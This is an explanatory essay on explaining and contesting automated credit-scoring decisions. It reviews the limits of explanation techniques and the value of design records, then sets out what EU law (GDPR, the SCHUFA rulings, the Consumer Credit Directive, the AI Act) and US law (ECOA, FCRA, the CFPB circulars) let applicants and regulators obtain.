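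Górski (2026) goes further in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, using credit scoring as an example to argue that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply with transparency rules on paper but consumers learn nothing they can use. The argument relies on a distinction between the context of discovery, meaning how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons they can offer for it. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the brain activity or passing thoughts that preceded the decision. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply report that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a score from a bureau should meet the same standard.

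Górski therefore wants lenders to state the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and the chain of argument leading to the decision. Under official EU guidelines on automated decisions, companies should similarly explain why they consider the data pertinent and how they built the profile. Górski also cites studies in which people were unsure how to interpret the output of common explanation techniques. Lawyers, who are used to facts and arguments, received text with the influential fragments marked. Górski thinks even the source code, weights and training data would not give consumers knowledge they could act on.

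That goes too far, because an applicant who learns that she lost 100 points for missing a payment she actually made knows exactly what to dispute. The comparison with judges also has a weakness, because a higher court can test a judge's stated reasons on appeal, while few people ever test a lender's letter. AlgorithmWatch's *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services* quotes two French researchers, Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, who compare a remote scoring system to a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer with orders to keep out people of colour can tell them that they are wearing the wrong shoes, which is an acceptable justification for refusing entry but a false one. A lender that can write its justification without reference to the calculation can do the same, so a regulator needs both the justification and the calculation.

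Most explanation techniques construct a reason after the model has produced its result. Babic and Cohen (2023) call such techniques "insincere-by-design" and consider them often of very little value to policymakers who want transparency. They suggest using interpretable models, which people can read directly, in some cases, though these may perform less well. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out in a white paper that an opaque model also limits a lender's own ability to tell whether a score is wrong. This makes it hard for the lender to justify the score to anyone else.

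### Errors nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make a narrower and more rigorous argument. The three researchers, who work in Munich and Tübingen, set aside the question of whether a lender's policy is fair. They ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a decision by its own standards, and define two ways in which a refusal can be wrong:

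- It is normatively incorrect if the person would in fact have repaid.
- It is epistemically incorrect if the person's true data put their real chance of repaying above the lender's threshold, so that a perfect model with correct data would have accepted them.

A clash between an explanation and common sense does not necessarily expose such mistakes, though many people expect it to. Two of the invented lender's applicants have each missed a payment and not moved house. One owes 49 per cent of her card limit, scores 660 and gets the loan. The other owes 51 per cent, scores 560 and does not. A counterfactual would tell the second applicant that owing slightly less would have got her the loan, and she could reasonably object that two such similar people should get the same answer. If she is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been to accept the first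 applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, even when common sense is correct, a counterfactual that clashes with it establishes only that the lender is wrong about some case at or near the applicant's own.

They reach similar results for two other techniques. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's results for people who resemble the applicant. If the sum indicates that asking for a bigger loan improves the chance of approval, this suggests that some of the model's probabilities are wrong. It is proof only if the weighted sum matches the model closely enough. Even then, the probabilities could be wrong without putting anyone on the wrong side of the threshold. Anchors looks for conditions under which similar people nearly always get the same decision. It can show that the model decides some nearby case wrongly but, like LIME, not that it decided the applicant's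 own case wrongly. Most predictive models make some mistakes, so this does not help the applicant much.

Freiesleben and colleagues think that other evidence can justify a reversal. In the simplest case, the data are wrong. If the missed payment was the bank's error, the same model gives the applicant a score of 650 once the record is corrected, and the lender cannot dispute that score without doubting its own model. A person can also produce evidence that the model does not use. A borrower who has moved house and can show a current payslip belongs to a group in which 5 per cent default, even though the model puts her risk at 19 per cent.

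They also count disagreement between equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, such as the random number that starts the procedure, and different choices lead to models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, of which 30 would accept the applicant and 70 would refuse her. Either 70 or 30 of the models are wrong, depending on whether she ought to be accepted or refused. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her, provided that her data are correct and the lender has no reason to prefer one model to another. This minimum cannot exceed 50 per cent, because it is the smaller of the two shares, so it is a better argument for having a person review the decision than for reversing it, although Freiesleben and colleagues hold that it can support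 a reversal.

### What factors and counterfactuals can still reveal

The paper's own example of wrong data depends on rerunning the model with one input corrected, which produces a counterfactual. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to query the model with a limited number of alternative inputs. They object to explanations on their own, which still leaves many uses for explanations combined with facts the applicant knows.

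Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard: information helps someone contest a decision if it reveals a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Forbidden inputs are the clearest case. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be grounds for a complaint on its own, even if another year of experience would also have secured the interview. Górski accepts this too, and gives the example of someone who discovers that a model discriminates by age and uses the discovery in court.

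The counterfactual is often only the first step. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who was turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. His case needed the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview, and evidence that his illness had affected the result but was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his previous jobs supported the last point. Someone without such reports could receive the same counterfactual and have no case.

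Another of their examples is an invented vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not have this rating if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to leave people with too much iron. He can argue that he is an exception only because he knows the causal reason behind the pattern, which he could not have learned from the model.

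Counterfactuals can reveal errors in the data if the company happens to choose the right one. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain figure would have been enough, she can see that hers is already below it, but if it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough, she learns nothing about the error. They conclude that showing her the record would be easier, and they are clearly right. A complete list of contributing factors would also alert her, since it would include the debt ratio.

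A forbidden input that appears in an explanation is strong evidence against a company, but the absence of one is only weak evidence in its favour. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept her if both were. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of forbidden characteristics, and ten characteristics have 1,023 combinations. Many models also leave out race but use inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for it, so there is no race entry to change. An explanation for one applicant may also reveal little about how the model treats others. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, find that counterfactuals and SHAP, a popular attribution method, are informative about simple models but can be uninformative about complex ones.

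### Looking for reasons in the design records

None of this explains why a lender uses house moves. When many people learn that an input counted, they rely on intuition to judge whether it makes sense. The law professor Pauline Kim would restrict models to inputs with an intuitive link to the outcome. Selbst and Barocas agree that intuition is good at catching absurd rules, but they warn that it also produces stories that feel coherent and are wrong. In the house-move example, most people would accept that moving is expensive and leaves less money for repayments, but that story is false for the first lender.

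Selbst and Barocas would rather have records of the values and constraints that shaped the project, of how these affected the model, and of how the firm uses the results. For a credit score, that includes the following choices:

- *The target.* A lender can try to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook. Huang and Grote cite a notorious example from medicine, where developers used patients' health costs as a substitute for their health needs.
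- *The training sample.* Traditional credit scorers tend not to spend extra money on data about people at the margins of society, so cost affects whom the model can judge well.
- *The inputs considered and dropped.* A developer may have rejected a more sensible input because it was too expensive to collect.
- *The validation results.* These show how well the model predicted loans it had not seen in training, and ideally how well the rejected versions did.
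- *The use of the score.* This covers the cut-off and whether borderline applicants go to a loan officer.

The choice of how to use a prediction can matter more than the model. Selbst and Barocas describe a predatory lender that uses an ordinary prediction of default to find good borrowers in neglected communities and charge them more than their risk warrants. Studying the model would not reveal what is wrong with this practice.

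Selbst and Barocas also imagine a lawsuit over a credit score that uses social media data and has a worse effect on black applicants. The applicants' lawyer asks the lead engineer why social media is relevant to credit. If the law requires an intuitive link, she can only answer "the data says so", and the lender loses. With design records, she might be able to show that her team tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including it reduced the racial gap. Or the records might show that more intuitive inputs would have performed equally well but cost far too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas think a court should hear both answers, though neither automatically excuses the lender. The first is a good argument, but the second is much weaker because almost any company can say that a fairer method was expensive.

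Records of this kind can also count against the company that kept them. Suppose the invented lender's file contains a test on 2,000 past loans that the developer held back from training, 200 of which went bad. The 200 borrowers with the lowest scores accounted for 88 of the bad loans when the model included house moves, and 87 when it did not. The lender could drop the input and still identify almost as many bad loans, which makes it difficult to defend taking ten points from everyone who has moved. The test does not show whether moving causes defaults, and even if the count had fallen to 60 without house moves, the lender would still have had to argue that using them was fair. Huang and Grote put that burden on developers and the organisations that use the models. They think experts should check the reliability of a model as a whole, because ordinary applicants cannot reasonably be expected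 to.

If nobody kept a record, there may be nothing to examine. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that people cannot contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded, but adds that a good record alone does not give anyone the right to contest. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with full documentation.

### Records written after the fact

Company employees write design records and may do so with a lawsuit in mind. Selbst and Barocas notice the danger in their own example. The engineer could have made up a story about social media, perhaps that people tend to have friends with similar credit scores, and it might have satisfied a court that wanted an intuitive link. She would know that the story might have little to do with why the model works. The same story could just as easily go into a design document. A lender that has used house moves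 for years could respond to the regulator's letter with a new memo about "residential stability" that looks much like one written at the start of the project.

Accurate records can still mislead if they leave things out. A team that tries 40 versions of a model and documents only the last one will appear to have made a single careful choice. If the team picked that version because it did best on the test loans, the results will also make the model look better than it is, because some of the 40 were bound to do well by luck.

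A regulator can use files saved automatically during development, with dates and earlier versions, to check whether the memo about residential stability existed before the complaint. Such files are harder to rewrite than a summary. If the lender has kept the 2,000 test loans and both versions of the model, the regulator can also run the test again and see whether it gets 88 and 87. It cannot repeat the discussion in which someone decided that catching one more bad loan was worth taking ten points from every applicant who had moved, so it has to rely on any dated minutes and on questioning the people who were there.

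## What European law lets people and authorities obtain

A European data protection authority can order the invented lender to hand over its 2,000 test loans and both versions of its model. The refused applicant can't demand these, but she can ask for the "logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, though only if a computer made a decision about her. German and Austrian courts have spent several years working out when a credit score counts as such a decision.

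### When a score is a decision

Article 15(1)(h) depends on Article 22, which applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The invented lender meets all three conditions, because it refuses applicants by applying a cut-off to its model's score, without anyone looking at the application.

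The SCHUFA case (*OQ v Land Hessen*, C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2023, began when a lender refused a woman called OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the bureau told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but kept the individual items and their weights secret. It added, as credit bureaus used to, that its customers make the actual decisions.

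If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have got the logic from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it and the lender would generally not have had the information. The Court closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, if another company "draws strongly" on that score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The Court relied on a finding by the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had sent it the case, that banks almost always refuse consumers whose scores are too low.

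The ruling also limits when a bureau may produce scores that count as decisions under Article 22. The article prohibits such decisions in principle, with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany had a suitable law, because the existing one regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The German parliament replaced that law in 2026.

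### Proving that the score was decisive

A refused applicant rarely knows how the bank reached its decision, so the dispute in Germany turned to who must prove that the score was decisive. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Bayreuth presumed in April 2025 that SCHUFA's score had been decisive, because SCHUFA is so central to the credit market and companies pay for its scores. Several higher courts were stricter with applicants. The higher court in Nuremberg left the burden of proof on the applicant, reasoning that the credit bureau cannot see how the bank decides either.

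The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, addressed the question in four judgments on 21 October 2026 (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had passed on about him in the previous twelve months. Each score came with a probability that he would meet his obligations. For enquiries from the same bank, this probability ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and SCHUFA did not explain why in its letter. The regional court in Chemnitz rejected his demand for an explanation of how SCHUFA had calculated the scores. The higher regional court in Dresden granted part of it, and SCHUFA appealed.

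SCHUFA won all four appeals. The federal court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*) and sent the cases back for a new hearing. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had actually harmed the claimants, but the federal court disagreed. It held that calculating a score is a decision and that SCHUFA's method is automated, but that a score affects someone significantly only if a third party mainly relies on it when deciding about a contract.

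The judges then made this much easier to prove. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was the main reason for the decision unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Six higher regional courts, including Nuremberg's, had required claimants to prove more. Banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the federal court did not accept this as a rebuttal because the duty does not establish how much weight they give the score in practice. To rebut the presumption, a bureau will probably need evidence from the bank, which is its own customer.

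Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption that a score caused a refusal that closely followed it, but objects that people now get an explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. The objection is fair, because someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and suspects that the bureau has misjudged them has the most to gain from an explanation now. Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least in those cases" where there is an automated decision. This wording leaves a little room for a wider right, but the federal court did not recognise one.

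Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, had reached the same result on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score can lead to an automatic refusal. The Austrian data protection authority had ordered the credit bureau to explain the logic, and a lower court upheld the order because scores of this kind decide such questions. The bureau appealed, asking whether it was enough that it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that neither this nor the mere possibility of harm was enough. It annulled the ruling because the lower court had never established whether the company made a decision about the man or how any decision had affected him.

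In Germany the requirement may leave people with the weakest claim to an explanation of their "base score", a general percentage that SCHUFA puts in its letters to consumers. The man in the leading case had a base score of 20.22 per cent out of a theoretical 100. SCHUFA says that it calculates this figure only to inform the person and never sends it to anyone else. If that is true, no company can have relied on it, and the federal court doubts that the GDPR gives anyone a right to have it explained. The court in Dresden has to establish the facts.

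### What the bureau has to explain

In January 2014 the same federal court had ruled that SCHUFA could keep secret its formula, the general values that go into it, the weights of the individual elements and the way it forms comparison groups (Blasek 2025). The court based this on an earlier German data protection act, whose drafters, it found, had wanted secrecy to take priority over transparency. The 2026 judgments are based instead on the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

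If a score was decisive, a letter like the one SCHUFA sent in 2023 is no longer enough. That letter listed types of data, such as past payment problems, recent credit activity and length of credit history, and rated each on a scale from "++" to "--". The federal court requires SCHUFA to explain what criteria it uses for these ratings and how it weighs the types of data against each other. SCHUFA must also address obvious questions, such as why the same bank received such different figures for the same man. As in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it does not have to supply a complex formula.

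The weights have therefore lost the blanket protection they had in 2014, but the letter can still omit a complex formula. For a scorecard, this distinction would matter little, because someone who knows all the ratings and weights can more or less reconstruct the formula. For other models, the weights can leave out much of how the score was calculated. The invented lender could tell its refused applicant that missed payments and card balances count equally, and that each counts four times as much as a house move. This matches the 40, 40 and 10 in its formula, but those weights account for only 90 of the 150 points she lost. The other 60 came from the combination of a missed payment and a high balance. An explanation that omits the combination does not tell her how the lender used her data, so it should not satisfy the court's test.

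The Dresden court had also ordered SCHUFA to explain the score's *Aussagekraft* (informative value). The federal court found no such right in the GDPR, because a right of access to one's own data does not extend to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. It also found both "Aussagekraft" and the phrase "the criteria that influence the score most strongly" too vague for a court order. A claimant can avoid this vagueness by asking for something countable, such as "the five types of data that lowered my score of 3 March the most, with the weight of each".

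### Who decides what stays secret

SCHUFA argued that explaining the weights would reveal its protected algorithm. The federal court did not accept this as a general objection, because even a real trade secret is not absolutely protected. It left the weighing of interests to a court or data protection authority, as the Court of Justice of the European Union had required.

A company that wants to withhold information should therefore identify it and explain what harm disclosure would do. The invented lender might reasonably withhold the results of its experiments with rejected inputs, which a competitor could use and the applicant does not need. It has little justification for hiding the fact that her missed payment lowered her score by 100 points, because she needs her own figures to contest the refusal and they would be of little use to a competitor.

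German civil courts can handle such material under section 273a of the code of civil procedure, in force since April 2025. A judge can classify information as confidential, which bars the people involved in the case from using or disclosing it outside the proceedings. This protects the company from competitors, but the claimant's side can normally still see the information. If the company also wants to keep it from the claimant, the judge has to weigh whether the claimant can contest the decision without it.

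### What an authority can obtain

Under Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR, data protection authorities can obtain access to all personal data and other information they need for their tasks, without having to show that a score was decisive. They can also carry out audits and, subject to national procedural law, enter a company's premises and examine its equipment. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority could therefore examine how SCHUFA calculates the base score even if no consumer has a right to an explanation of it.

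The authority can also ask for reasons that the applicant has no clear right to. Under Article 5, personal data must be relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, and a company must be able to show that it complies. The hypothetical lender would have to explain why it needs data on house moves, which would be difficult given its own test results.

The authority can use these powers only to enforce data protection law. It can investigate whether an input is relevant and whether the data are accurate, but it has no general mandate to decide whether a lender's cut-off is too cautious. Its staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so they cannot simply pass the model on to the person who complained. The authority can, however, order the company to give that person a proper answer.

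An authority may also decline to act. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018, and he rejected her complaint in June 2020 because he saw no proof that SCHUFA had broken German law. After the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, her case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in her favour on 19 December 2025, more than seven years after she complained. According to a summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, general information was not enough. SCHUFA had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her, and the commissioner had to take action against SCHUFA, although he could choose how. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the disputed score was 85.96 per cent.

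### Consumer loans

Lenders have a separate duty to explain under Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225). If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant if it used automated processing.

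Under the GDPR, a bank can argue that its employee made the decision and that the score was only one of several things the employee considered. This argument fails under Article 18, which applies if the assessment "involves" automated processing. The applicant does not have to show that the score was decisive.

Member states must turn the directive into national law, and it covers only consumer credit. It does not cover an ordinary phone contract like CK's, a tenancy or a job application, and mortgages have their own directive. The duty to explain also falls on the lender, and a bank that bought its score from a bureau may know little more than the number. The Court tried to close this gap in OQ's case. Article 19 helps a little, because a lender that refuses credit based on what it found in a database must name the database and the categories of data it took into account. The applicant then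 knows which bureau to ask and has a document that connects the bureau to the refusal.

Member states had to adopt the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later. Germany missed the first deadline, but its act of 12 May 2026, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), took effect on time on 20 November 2026. The act also contains new rules on scoring.

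### Section 37a of the German data protection act

Section 37a of the federal data protection act contains those rules and replaces the section that the Wiesbaden court had doubted. The committee text in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) permits automated scoring for contracts and by credit bureaus, subject to conditions. Scorers may not use age, sex, names, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, address data or specially protected data such as health data. They must be able to show, by a scientifically recognised statistical method, that the data they use are relevant to the prediction.

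Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, complained that the draft failed to create legal certainty, and objected in particular to its blanket ban on address data. It is unclear whether the ban would stop the invented lender from using a recent house move, which is information about addresses but does not reveal where anyone lives. According to Rijo, SCHUFA classes the number of a person's addresses as "general data", separate from "address data". The lender could argue that the ban covers only the address itself, and a court might agree.

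Anyone who creates a score must tell the person the following on request, in clear and simple language and normally within a month:

- the personal data and criteria used
- the relative weights of the categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria, that influence the score most strongly
- the informative value of the specific score
- the scores created and who received them.

Scorers have to keep this information for a year. People can also contest a decision based on a score, state their view and have a human being decide.

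The list includes the *Aussagekraft* that the federal court had found no right to a month earlier. It is unclear what a bureau must write under this heading. A useful answer would give the record of similar people, for example that 960 of 1,000 past customers with this score paid as agreed, and say how many cases the figure is based on. The section also uses the phrase "influence most strongly", which is almost the same as the wording the court considered too vague for an order. Judges may be more lenient now that the phrase is in a statute, but it would be safer to ask for a definite number of criteria.

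The new section's wording does not require a person to have been refused before making the request. This would meet much of Hubrig's objection. The section would probably cover the base score too, because it applies to bureaus' predictions of whether people can and will pay, if those predictions take unpaid debts into account. But a bureau could argue that Germany had no power to require an explanation of a score that has never significantly affected anyone. When the Wiesbaden court referred OQ's case, it reasoned that member states can add their own rules only where scoring is an automated decision under Article 22. The bureau's argument is plausible, and no ruling on the new section has settled it.

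### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, contains another right to an explanation. Article 86 applies if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, unless the system is used to detect fraud. The right applies even if a person makes the final decision, so a bank cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign off the score.

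Article 86's wording plainly covers credit scoring, but the article may apply to much less of it than it seems to, partly because some scoring models may not be AI systems in the Act's sense. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission named logistic regression among the established methods that can fall outside the definition. A lender with a traditional scorecard could rely on this, but a lender whose model uses hundreds of decision trees could not. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and it would be strange if a person's right to an explanation depended on which method the lender had used to fit its weights.

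Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR right to an explanation, which the Court of Justice of the European Union has recognised, covers fully automated refusals, and the Consumer Credit Directive covers most ordinary loans. In lending, Article 86 therefore matters mainly when an employee refuses a mortgage after looking at a score. It adds more outside lending, for instance when an employer uses a high-risk system to help choose among job applicants. The request always goes to the organisation that made the decision, so a bureau that only supplies scores does not have to answer it.

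It is also uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amendment to the Act took effect that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. In the Commission's proposal for the amendment, the postponement covered the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, the right already exists. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An organisation could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Until a court decides, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR or the national credit rules and cite Article 86 only as an additional ground.

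The Act also gives powers to market surveillance authorities, which for regulated banks are normally the financial supervisors. Under Article 74 they can get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and the data its developer used to train and test it. They can see the source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have not been enough. Authorities could use these powers to obtain much of the evidence behind an input, but developers may not write the documentation the Act requires until the postponed duties apply.

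### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission also proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. They would not change the wording of Article 15(1)(h), but they would rewrite Article 22 to list the cases in which companies may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make automated refusals easier to defend, but companies would still have to explain them.

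A change to Article 12 could matter more to someone who wants the logic, because it would let companies refuse a request for access, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. At present people do not have to give a reason for asking. A bureau might argue that an applicant who wants the weights in order to sue over a refused loan has another purpose. This argument would be weak, because the Court of Justice of the European Union bases the right to an explanation on the need to contest decisions, but it could delay an answer by months.

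### Who can obtain which reasons

The table shows how the law in force in December 2026 applies to the six kinds of reason. The second column covers cases where the score was decisive for a refusal.

| Kind of reason | Refused person, under the GDPR | Person in Germany, under section 37a | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the calculation runs | A description of the procedure and principles applied, but no right to a complex formula | The criteria and the most important weights | The formula, the code and a working copy, if needed for its task |
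| Contributing factors | Which data counted, how the scorer rated them and how it weighed them | The data used and the most important weights, on the wording even without a refusal | Yes, by running the model |
| Counterfactuals | A scorer may explain its result this way, but nobody has settled whether it must | Not mentioned | Yes, by running the model |
| Evidential reasons | No | The informative value of the score, but not the evidence for each input | The training and test records, and proof that the inputs are relevant |
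| Causal reasons | No | No | Any studies the company has |
| Justification | The criteria, but not clearly a reason for choosing them | No | The company's case that its use of the data is lawful, relevant and necessary |

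## What US law lets people and agencies obtain

An American lender that refuses a loan has to notify the applicant, normally within 30 days, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 federal law against discrimination in lending, the lender must give specific reasons, which can be just a few words long, or tell the applicant how to get them. The applicant does not have to prove that a score was decisive, a point German claimants spent years arguing about.

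### The adverse action notice

Lawyers call this letter an adverse action notice. A lender must also send one if it closes someone's account or worsens the terms, unless it does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that kind. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, publishes an official commentary on it. ECOA protects lenders from liability if they follow the commentary in good faith.

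Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the commentary on notices, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. If the lender based its decision on a score, it may name only factors in that score and may not omit any that was a principal reason. It must disclose the actual reason even if the link with creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant". The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.

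This comment applies directly to unintuitive models. If a house move were a principal reason for a refusal, the hypothetical lender would have to say so, even if nobody there could explain why people who move default more often. It could not substitute a more sensible-sounding reason, such as "unstable finances". The applicant would at least learn that the lender counts house moves against people, and could correct the record if she hadn't moved.

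But the lender would not have to defend the practice. According to another comment, it need not describe how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant refused for "age of automobile" may not know whether the car was too old or too new.

The notice therefore only has to name the contributing factors, without giving their direction or size. It can leave out the other five kinds of reason: the calculation, the counterfactuals, the evidence, the causes and the justification. The invented lender could write "missed payment; card balance" to the applicant who scored 550. Both reasons are true, but she would not learn that each lowered her score by 40 points and that the combination lowered it by another 60. Correcting either one would therefore have raised her score by 100 points to 650, above the cut-off of 620.

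The lender could probably leave out her house move, which lost her only 10 of the 150 points. Regulation B does not set a number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help. Under the commentary, lenders can choose the reasons in various ways, such as by comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and these methods can produce different lists.

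Lenders can't avoid the duty to give reasons by having an employee make the final decision. If the invented lender sends everyone who scores between 600 and 640 to a loan officer, and the officer refuses someone in that band, the commentary requires reasons from both the score and the officer's review. If the officer refuses an applicant who passed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the officer's review. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a genuine human decision can defeat a claim to information about the logic. Applicants can sue under ECOA, and a court can award an individual up to $10,000 in punitive damages on top of any actual loss.

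### Key factors behind a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates credit bureaus and the companies that use their reports, requires a lender that used a credit score in a refusal to disclose the score and a different list, the "key factors" that lowered it. The act defines these as "all relevant elements or reasons adversely affecting the credit score" of that person, in order of importance. The list normally has at most four factors, but a fifth is allowed if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the person.

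Applicants learn a little more from the order of the key factors than an ECOA notice has to include, but they don't learn how many points each factor took off their score. A company that uses a FICO score can usually get the factors from the bureau with the score, so it can comply without seeing the formula.

The commentary states that listing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and not necessarily the refusal. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with a credit score of 780 because her income is too low. The key factors might be a short credit history and two recent enquiries. Both lowered her score slightly, but she could spend years building a longer history and still be refused. ECOA requires the bank to tell her that her income was the reason.

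FCRA also requires employers, landlords and insurers to tell people when they take adverse action against them because of a consumer report, a file that a credit bureau or similar company sells about someone. The source of a record can therefore matter as much as its content, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rent payments. A lender that bought an applicant's rent history from a reporting company must identify that company, and the applicant can then ask it for a free copy and dispute any mistakes. If the lender found the same payments in bank statements the applicant supplied, there is no reporting company to identify.

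### The two CFPB circulars

Lenders that adopted machine learning might not know which factors had decided a case. In May 2022 the CFPB said in Circular 2022-03 that these lenders still had to give specific reasons, even if their models were too complex to explain.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, and some lenders ticked the nearest one. The CFPB's second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), said that this breaks the law if the reason ticked is not the real one. A lender whose model marks someone down for their profession would probably break the law by writing "insufficient projected income", even if the lender believes the profession matters because of future earnings.

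The circular also covers existing customers. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason, and the lender may have to name the type of shop or goods. The CFPB cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit reduced credit lines partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

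Such inputs are likely to become more common. The Federal Reserve's periodical *Consumer Compliance Outlook* describes the growing use of "alternative data", meaning information not normally in a credit file or loan application. Its *Alternative Data* (2026) considers records of money entering and leaving a bank account the most promising kind, but the term also covers a person's education and "digital footprint". Applicants are unlikely to guess that any of this information counted unless the lender tells them.

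The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) records the withdrawal and its citation in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, in its entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The second circular, published in the Federal Register on 17 April 2024, appears to remain in place, since NCLC's entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) shows no withdrawal. It repeats the first circular's main point that the notice duty also applies to "black-box" models.

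The status of either circular does not change a lender's legal duties, because circulars are policy statements that bind no one outside the agency. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary, none of which makes an exception for complicated models. Besides the CFPB, state attorneys general, bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce that duty within their own areas.

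### The 2026 fair lending changes

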